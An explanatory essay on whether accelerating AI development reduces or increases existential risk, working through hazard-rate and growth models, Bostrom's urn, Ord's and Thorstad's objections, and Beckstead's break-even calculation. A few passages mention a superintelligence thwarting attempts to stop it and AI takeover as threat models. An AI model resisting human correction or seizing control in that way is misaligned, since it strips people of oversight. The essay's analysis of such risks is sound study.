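# Does faster AI development reduce or increase catastrophic risk from technology?

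## What is being compared

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The field covers asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most of its researchers worry more about human inventions: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). AI is unusual among these because a system capable enough to endanger everyone might also be capable enough to protect people from the other inventions. Developing it faster could therefore plausibly reduce or increase the total risk.

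Most of the arguments concern only *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not count in most of the calculations unless it led to one.

### Two opposed claims

Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argues that the safest course is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom, a philosopher, defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. If such a thing is feasible, he reasons, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk whatever it does now. A superintelligence could also help to reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Humanity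 may therefore avoid the nanotechnology risk altogether if superintelligence comes first, but will have to survive both if it comes second. With made-up probabilities of 5% that nanotechnology proves fatal and 10% that superintelligence does, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, compared with 90% for superintelligence alone.

The opposing claim starts from the conflict between haste and care. In the same paper, Bostrom warned that the first superintelligence might have no rival and might thwart any attempt to stop it, so a mistake by well-meaning programmers could be impossible to fix. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls the plan to develop AI before other technologies "reordering". He argues that its main drawback is that it leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue goals that are good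 for people. In the invented numbers above, the whole gain would vanish if haste raised the risk from superintelligence from 10% to just 14.5%.

AI raises other worries besides loss of control. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to speed up progress in every other field, including advanced weaponry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons and takeover by the humans who control the AI as risks alongside takeover by the AI itself. It also suggests that the same burst of progress could produce much better tools for coordination and government. So AI might bring forward some of the dangers that people want its help with.

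McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk this century, which are about 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are one scholar's judgements, and nobody can check them against a record. If they are roughly right, AI is more dangerous than any single threat it would protect against, but not much more dangerous than all of them together, since McAleese puts the combined risk from other future technologies at about 8%.

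Both claims assume that AI will become very powerful. Someone who expects it to remain an ordinary tool should expect it to have little effect on catastrophic risk.

### Adding risk up over time

To compare a danger that is present every year with one that comes all at once, we need a common measure. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) sets out the usual one, which is based on the *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the *cumulative risk*, X, and the probability of survival is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

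At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over 100 years is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and humanity's chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. Over 1,000 years at the same rate, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, but when it is small it nearly equals the probability of not surviving.

If the hazard rate never falls, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, however small the yearly rate. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, successive centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to the cumulative risk. The total never exceeds 0.2, which gives humanity about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. *Time of perils* is the name for the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives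 this period. People who want AI to protect humanity are in effect proposing a way to bring about that fall.

*State risk* is the risk from remaining in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as an example. If nobody can deflect them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Transition risk*, also called step risk, comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology. The entry's clearest example is the creation of advanced AI. State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Transition risk favors neither hurrying nor waiting by default, because the better choice depends on whether waiting makes the change safer.

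The hazard rate covers both ongoing risk and the one-off risk of a transition, which appears as a spike in the rate. A one-off risk of 10% adds about 0.105 to the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate summed over time), the same amount as 105 years of ongoing risk at 0.1% a year.

Real technologies are harder to sort than these examples. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count a frontier virology laboratory as a source of transition risk, because the danger comes from running the experiment. But if the experiment yields a recipe for a pathogen, the recipe creates a state risk that remains afterwards. McAleese treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single spike in risk, then adds that if hardware became so cheap that anyone could build one on a personal computer, the world might face very high state risk. The distinction matters because AI used for protection could still cut short a lasting danger,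 but would come too late to help with a dangerous transition that had already happened.

### The urn of inventions

In a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

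His main example is an imagined history in which a metal object, a battery and two sheets of glass are enough to make an atomic bomb. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the imagined history, almost everyone would refrain from building a bomb, but among billions of people, plausibly hundreds would each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

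Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause such devastation. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so someone can accept the hypothesis and still think extinction unlikely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident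 that it is false.

Mass destruction by individuals is only one way for a technology to be a black ball. A technology might give powerful states an incentive to strike first. It might give millions of people an incentive to do slightly damaging things that add up to disaster, as could happen if global warming were several times worse than it is. Or it might carry a danger that nobody has noticed. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. During the Manhattan Project, physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they got that right. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the atmospheric one.

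Better analysis, by AI or anyone else, is most obviously useful for hidden dangers of this sort. But Bostrom points out that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. He imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that there was a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would take ten more years of study. They would have wanted to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

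In the simple version of Bostrom's urn, nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, so the only choice is how fast to draw. Bostrom therefore adds that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, that strings tie certain balls together so that pulling one drags out others, and that many hands reach in at once. AI can be a black ball itself, or a ball tied to dangerous discoveries in biology and weaponry. It could also help people tell which discoveries are dangerous before making them, or help civilisation out of the semi-anarchic condition. In one of Bostrom's own sketches, algorithms monitor a camera feed from every person on Earth for signs of preparation for mass destruction, a protection that many people would consider a danger in its own right.

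### What "faster" means

Arguments about speed often conflate three questions. The first is whether all progress should go faster, including progress on safety measures (*uniform acceleration*). The second is whether AI should go faster while other technologies keep their pace (*selective acceleration*). The third is whether anyone should ever build advanced AI. The answers can differ, since a person may welcome faster progress in general but want AI held back, or may want AI built eventually but late.

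The newsletter article *AI acceleration* mixes the questions together. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI risk. That is correct if the danger builds up during the time between steps. But if the danger comes from taking each step, ten steps are equally dangerous at either speed, or more dangerous at the higher speed if haste makes people careless. The article also appeals to a "Kuznets curve", on which risk first rises with technology and then falls as richer societies spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model includes such a curve, but it represents the whole state of technology with a single number. Their finding that faster growth would probably not raise cumulative risk under optimal policy therefore applies to uniform acceleration, and does not settle whether AI should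 advance faster than everything else.

Public appeals differ in the same way. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, seeks a prohibition on developing superintelligence and has more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, which calls only for tools to steer the pace, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

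"Faster" also needs a baseline, and the first thing to specify is how much sooner advanced AI would arrive. The *background risk* is the risk from everything other than advanced AI. If it is 0.1% a year, an AI that removed all of it would avoid about 0.1 percentage points of risk by arriving one year sooner, and about one percentage point by arriving ten years sooner.

How AI development is sped up or slowed matters as much as when a given capability arrives. A company can reach that capability sooner by hiring more researchers or by skipping safety tests, and skipping tests is plainly worse for AI risk. McAleese argues that if AI research is delayed while computer hardware keeps improving, more teams, including poorly funded ones, will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, whereas slower hardware progress would keep the builders few and visible. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma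 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a consensus among leading AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. If one did, it might change which laboratory reaches a capability first but hardly affect when that happens. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", quoted in Fortune (2026), say that the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

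The comparison also depends on what else stays the same. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree that takes a day to say hello. If he is right, speeding up AI leaves law and regulation roughly where they were, so the acceleration is selective whether or not anybody intended it. The pace can also vary within AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that people have some control over the timing of particular applications even when they cannot change the pace of AI as a whole. This makes room for *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive.

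### Four quantities to estimate

Answering the question requires an estimate of the background risk and of the share of it that AI would remove in practice, allowing for warnings that nobody acts on. It also requires an estimate of the dangers that AI would add to the background, such as new weapons or wider access to existing ones. Finally, it requires an estimate of how much more likely the arrival of advanced AI is to end in catastrophe if it comes a year earlier.

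Suppose, using invented figures, that the background risk is 0.1% a year, that AI would remove 60% of it, and that AI would add new dangers worth 0.02% a year. Having AI one year earlier would then avoid 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 percentage points of risk, so hurrying would lower the total only if it raised AI's own risk by less than 0.04 points. If the added dangers came to 0.08% a year instead, each year with AI would be more dangerous than a year without it, and hurrying could lower the total only if the earlier AI were also safer.

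## Whether faster progress in all technologies raises or lowers risk

Faster progress in all technologies would bring vaccines and safety measures sooner, as well as weapons. Whether this would make an existential catastrophe more likely depends mainly on whether the danger comes from possessing dangerous technologies or from inventing them, and on whether the world ever becomes safe. In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner conclude that concern for long-term survival should typically be a reason to speed technology up. They start with a model that contains no governments or safety spending.

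### Less time at each level of danger

The first model describes the state of technology with one number, A, which rises forever. The hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on A. A given level of technology might include the ability both to engineer pathogens and to make vaccines against them, and δ(A) is the danger that remains despite such protections. It can rise or fall as technology advances, but it always stays above zero.

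To find the cumulative risk, X, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard rate level by level instead of year by year. If technology advances at speed Ȧ (the dot means "rate of change"), humanity spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit of progress, so:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Each level of technology adds to cumulative risk an amount equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard rate at each level. If a dangerous range of technology levels has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and takes 50 years to cross, it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. At double the speed, it takes 25 years and adds 0.05.

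If the hazard rate is rising with technology, faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at dangerous levels it would have reached anyway. It also makes the next decade more dangerous than it would have been, so people living through the acceleration might well think it a mistake.

A temporary acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over time, X, to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, and only a permanent acceleration might change that, by making X finite. So in this model faster progress either lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged.

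Stopping progress, however, is fatal, because the hazard rate then never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to repeat the last century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

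The speedup has to last, though. If a burst of progress is followed by an equal slowdown, technology gets ahead of its old path for a while and then rejoins it. Humanity doesn't skip any dangerous period, and it spends some years at a higher level of technology than it otherwise would have, which is worse if the higher level is more dangerous.

The bigger weakness is that this model doesn't explain why the hazard rate would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has mostly raised the risk so far, people who speed it up for the sake of safety are acting on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

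### Safety as a luxury

They expect a reversal because they think rich societies buy more safety. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them, and they have a more valuable future to lose.

In the second model, a planner decides each year what fraction, x, of the consumption that technology makes possible people should actually enjoy. The rest goes on safety, for example through bans on risky kinds of production or spending on pandemic detection. Actual consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard rate is:

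δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here the constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. Because α is positive, new technology in the model always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, which is the pessimists' main point. Because β is greater than 1, safety spending has diminishing returns. Because β exceeds α, society can always lower the hazard rate by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

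The last ingredient is the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, which is 2 if γ is 1 and about 2.8 if γ is 1.5. The planner maximises utility over time but discounts the future, so the argument does not depend on caring much about distant generations.

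At first, the planner's best choice is to sacrifice no consumption, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner begins to give up consumption for safety. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate then falls towards zero quickly enough for X to be finite. This rise and fall is the Kuznets curve of risk, named after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

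Survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1. Raising consumption by 1% brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ), while raising the hazard rate by 1% does damage proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future. On the best path, the planner keeps the benefit and the damage equal. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, and the hazard rate must shrink with it. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total hazard over all time finite, so catastrophe is still certain.

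Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, citing macroeconomic research that puts it above 1, including evidence from how much people choose to work. They apply this value to societies far richer than any that has existed, so the model's results depend heavily on extrapolation.

#### A ten-year leap

Their worked example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and places the present in year 75. Technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. They assume that today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The hazard rate rises until about year 100 and then declines. In this example, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever from today onwards.

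Now suppose that technology suddenly jumps to where it would otherwise have been in ten years, which makes A about 22% higher. Humanity skips ten years in which the hazard rate would have climbed from 0.1% to about 0.12%. The avoided cumulative risk is:

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

A gain of ten years in every field of human progress multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to about 65.7%.

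All of that gain comes from skipping ten dangerous years. In the example, the planner would not have started spending on safety during those years, so the leap does not make policy stricter at a given level of technology. A more gradual acceleration could also make policy stricter, because people who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to protect and may spend more on safety before the growth arrives. The avoided risk is proportional to the assumed hazard rate, so if the true rate were 0.01% a year, skipping the same ten years would avoid only a tenth as much.

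After year 100, the hazard rate declines very slowly. With these parameters, it eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, and only about 0.03 of that builds up before the peak. More than nine-tenths of the risk therefore comes after society has started spending on safety. In the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader called riceissa asked why the graphs in an early draft span hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. The graphs span centuries because wealth takes that long to make the world safer in this model. Riceissa also noticed that over the first hundred years of one graph, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction.

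### Doubts that the danger will pass

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is any good reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. He points out that people usually think existential risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. Anyone who believes in a time of perils has to explain why it will end soon. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

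One explanation is that humanity will grow wiser. Toby Ord, for example, hopes it will acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would consider the safety of at most 20 times as many people as their governments do. He thinks this could not reduce the risk nearly enough. Another explanation is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes.

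Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he has several objections to it. He was writing about an earlier version, published by Aschenbrenner alone in 2020, in which risk came from how much people consume. Thorstad says this makes sense for climate change, but that the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from technological knowledge, which would be just as dangerous if people consumed less. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to his criticism. They seem to be right on this point, since the hazard rate now rises with technology itself whenever policy stays the same.

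Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer. Safety technologies can be dangerous too. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it, and Thorstad notes that some leading researchers on existential risk oppose developing such systems for this reason. In their new model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule out the general form of this problem by assuming that β exceeds α, so that society can always buy safety faster than technology creates danger. They accept that if this were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

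Thorstad also questions whether societies will spend the right amount on safety, because they face two problems that a single planner acting for the whole world would not. First, safety from extinction is a global public good, so a country that pays for it receives only a fraction of the benefit. Second, politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to pay for benefits that arrive in fifty.

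Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They argue that growth still helps if governments will eventually balance consumption against safety, so the policy failure would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh that benefit. Some evidence suggests that current policy is far from optimal. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom they cite, estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade could cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. That would be a large return on less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and any spending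 that also reduces smaller disasters. Even so, they model how wealth would improve safety in a well-governed world, and the real world may take much longer to become as safe.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that the time of perils ends because AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says the possibility raises too many difficult questions to settle in one paper. But it is one of the main hopes of people who want AI sooner, and a growth model with a gradual wealth effect does not capture it.

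### When the danger comes from the step itself

So far all the risk has been state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for a January 2025 conference give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. To cover such cases, they let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much more dangerous each year becomes when progress speeds up. If ζ is 0, speed has no direct effect and the model is the same as before. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate.

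If policy never changes, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on each unit of progress, so the risk per unit changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no difference to cumulative risk, because each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are under way. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his growth models.

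The result changes if a planner is already giving up some consumption for safety. When faster progress raises the hazard rate, the planner gives up more consumption. Acceleration then lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, as in the worked example, this threshold is 5. For these values, the table shows how a brief doubling of the speed of progress would change the risk from each unit of progress.

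| ζ | Policy stays the same | Planner already restrains risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.57 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.62 |

The higher threshold in the right-hand column, which makes acceleration look very safe, applies only once the planner has started to sacrifice consumption. Before then, the planner has no reason to react to a small increase in speed, so the threshold is still 1. In the worked example, the sacrifices begin around year 100, which is 25 years from now.

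The model also assumes that a single sacrifice reduces the risk from every experiment under way at the time. If halving the risk from an experiment requires people to halve their consumption while it lasts, they have to do so twice for two experiments in a row but only once for two at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for measures like wastewater monitoring, which can detect a new pathogen whichever laboratory it came from. It doesn't fit safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk, and they expect that in other plausible models good policy would not make acceleration safer.

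If all the risk came from transitions, stopping altogether would be safest, because humanity would then never carry out the more dangerous experiments. Slowing down would only postpone them. In reality both kinds of risk exist, and the December 2025 version of the paper focuses on the balance between them. In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

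2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes the new version's explanation of the trade-off. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk while reducing state risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger.

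An argument against stopping progress is not automatically an argument for speeding it up, because the safest growth rate could be positive but lower than the current one. Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year, and that transition risk rises with the square of the speed of progress. If transition risk at today's speed is also 0.1% a year, today's speed is the safest. If it is 0.4%, the safest speed is half of today's, and if it is 0.025%, the safest speed is double. These numbers are invented. To know whether to speed up or slow down, one would have to know how large the two kinds of risk are now.

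### Bringing the end forward

Toby Ord's objection concerns when a catastrophe happens as well as how likely it is. In an essay for Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines a graph of humanity's quality of life, which generally slopes upwards over time. Advancing all progress by one year shifts the whole curve one year to the left, so people are better off at any given date. This is a standard economic argument for progress. Ord objects that it ignores humanity's end, which may also come a year earlier.

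Suppose humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out. Advancing progress by a year then means skipping one year at today's quality of life and gaining an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. Now suppose humanity will end because of something it invents. Advancing progress by a year then also brings the end forward by a year, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to a listener who skips a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, and so reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

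The value of the exchange therefore depends heavily on which kind of ending is more likely, but also on the size of the gain. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, the exchange gains the equivalent of nine present-day years if the end date is fixed and loses one if it moves. A 10% chance that the date is fixed would then be enough for the exchange to break even.

Natural disasters are the clearest examples of fixed end dates, but they are rare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on how long humans and other mammals have survived, that natural risks have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. If humanity ends in the next few centuries, humans will probably have caused it. Ord says that if we knew humans would cause the end, advancing all progress would be bad.

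This seems to directly contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who also study catastrophes of human origin, but the two models differ in what faster progress brings forward. In Ord's moving-date case, the dangers are attached to particular advances, so humanity still meets all of them, only sooner. Its chance of being alive in 2100 becomes what its chance of being alive in 2101 would have been. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state-risk model, the hazard rate in 2100 becomes what it would have been in 2101, but humanity skips a year's worth of danger on the way, so its chance of surviving is higher.

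An invention that always kills everyone soon after its discovery fits Ord's assumption that faster progress brings the catastrophe forward. A nuclear arsenal better fits the assumption that risk accumulates over time, because it creates some risk of war every year it exists. If progress eventually makes such a war less likely, getting there a year sooner avoids a year of risk. Ord lists nuclear war among the endings that progress would bring forward, which fits the invention of the bomb better than the risk from bombs that already exist.

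The two sides also measure different things. If ζ is 1 and policy never changes, acceleration would make a catastrophe happen sooner without changing the probability that one ever happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count this as neutral, while Ord counts it as a loss. In an extreme case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain, so acceleration cannot make it more likely but can shorten the time humanity has left. If γ were 0.5 and the other parameters of the worked example stayed the same, the hazard rate would eventually settle at about 0.5% a year, giving an expected survival time of about 200 years. Stopping technology at today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year would give about 1,000 years.

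Ord argues that the case for advancing progress is missing a step, and that people who cannot supply it should try to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. He does not claim that progress is bad overall, and his argument allows that it may be better than stagnation.

### Speeding up technology but not safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example of how selective acceleration can go wrong. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where A is technology and x now stands for the state of laws, policies and safety tools, with lower values being safer. Safety improves over time at a rate that does not depend on how fast technology advances. If x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2).

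If k is 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). Its sum over all time is 2, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. Raising k to 1.5 speeds up technology and nothing else. The hazard rate becomes (1 + t)^(−0.5), which still falls, but so slowly that its sum over all time is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. By t = 99, the sum has reached 18, compared with 1.8 on the slower path.

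If technology and safety had both moved at double speed instead, the hazard rate would have been (1 + 2t)^(−1.5), which sums to 1 over all time and gives about a 37% chance of survival. From the same starting point, uniform acceleration therefore nearly triples the chance of survival, while selective acceleration reduces it to zero.

In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bringing forward risky technologies without also bringing forward those that reduce risk does not necessarily lower cumulative risk. AI development looks more like this selective case than like faster progress in all technologies, because laws and treaties do not automatically speed up with it.

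One way AI could turn out to be more like the balanced case is by speeding up work on safety. But in the example above, if k rises from 0.5 to 1.5, safety has to improve as (1 + t)^(−3) instead of (1 + t)^(−2) to bring cumulative risk back to where it was. Safety tools that improve somewhat faster than before may not be enough, since they have to keep up with the new pace of technology.

The other is that governments and companies respond to faster AI with stricter precautions, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would. Economic theory gives some reason to doubt this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the market exceeds a critical size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The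 model also suggests that regulating the companies' resources, or giving them ways to commit to caution, can help in some circumstances. So policy could make AI development more like the balanced case, but the market will not necessarily do so on its own.

*Existential Risk and Growth* gives little support to people who oppose AI regulation. In its model, one of the main ways growth reduces risk is by making regulation become severe sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which some might read as saying that society should never give up much consumption for safety. They write that nothing in their paper supports that view.

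The wealth effect may also be too slow to help with transformative AI. In the worked example, it takes decades to begin and centuries to have most of its effect, so if transformative AI arrives soon, societies will face it with roughly the wealth and institutions they have now. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that faster growth could reduce risk by making societies rich enough to invest heavily in safety, but suggests that even a few years of differential technological development might be very valuable if transformative AI could come soon.

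## Calculating whether earlier AI lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth models represent technology as a single quantity, so they do not separate AI from the dangers it might remove. Deciding whether AI should come sooner requires weighing the risk from AI against the risk from everything else. Nick Beckstead tried this in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know which areas of science might be dangerous to speed up.

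### The break-even increase

Beckstead took his numbers from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. He also assumed that if people developed advanced AI safely, the remaining background risk would become negligible.

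On these assumptions, each year without AI adds 14/85, or about 0.16, percentage points of background risk. Getting AI a year sooner therefore lowers total risk unless it raises AI's own risk from 5% to more than about 5.16%. This proportional rise of 3.29% is the *break-even increase* for one year. The break-even increase is about 16% for five years and about 33% for ten.

The same reasoning works for any estimates. If background risk is B, spread over N years, then having AI k years sooner avoids k × B/N. If AI risk is A, a proportional increase of b adds b × A. Setting the two equal gives:

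b = k × B / (N × A) = k / (N × R)

where R is the ratio of AI risk to background risk. In Beckstead's case R is 5/14, or about 0.36.

The larger AI's share of total risk, the less AI risk can rise before it cancels the benefit of developing AI sooner. If AI is a tenth as dangerous as everything else together, developing it a year sooner lowers total risk unless doing so makes AI more than 11.8% riskier. If the two are equally dangerous, the limit is 1.2%, and if AI is ten times as dangerous, it is 0.12%. Developing AI sooner may avoid just as much background risk in the last case, but a small proportional rise in a large AI risk is enough to cancel that benefit.

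Beckstead did not estimate how much hurrying would raise AI risk, because he could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. As an illustration, he supposed that 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. That reduction averages 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the 0.16 points of background risk that a year of waiting adds, so hurrying would make humanity safer in an average year.

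The reduction in a given year can differ from the average. If research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk every year, the reduction falls from 0.17 points in the first year to 0.09 in the twentieth. In that case, humanity would do slightly better to wait briefly before speeding up AI development.

### Newer estimates

Beckstead had little confidence in the 2008 estimates and invited readers to try their own. Toby Ord's 2020 estimates are an obvious alternative. He put the total risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 6.7 percentage points for all other causes.

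In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered another set of forecasts through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecast probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, Rose Hadshar reports medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

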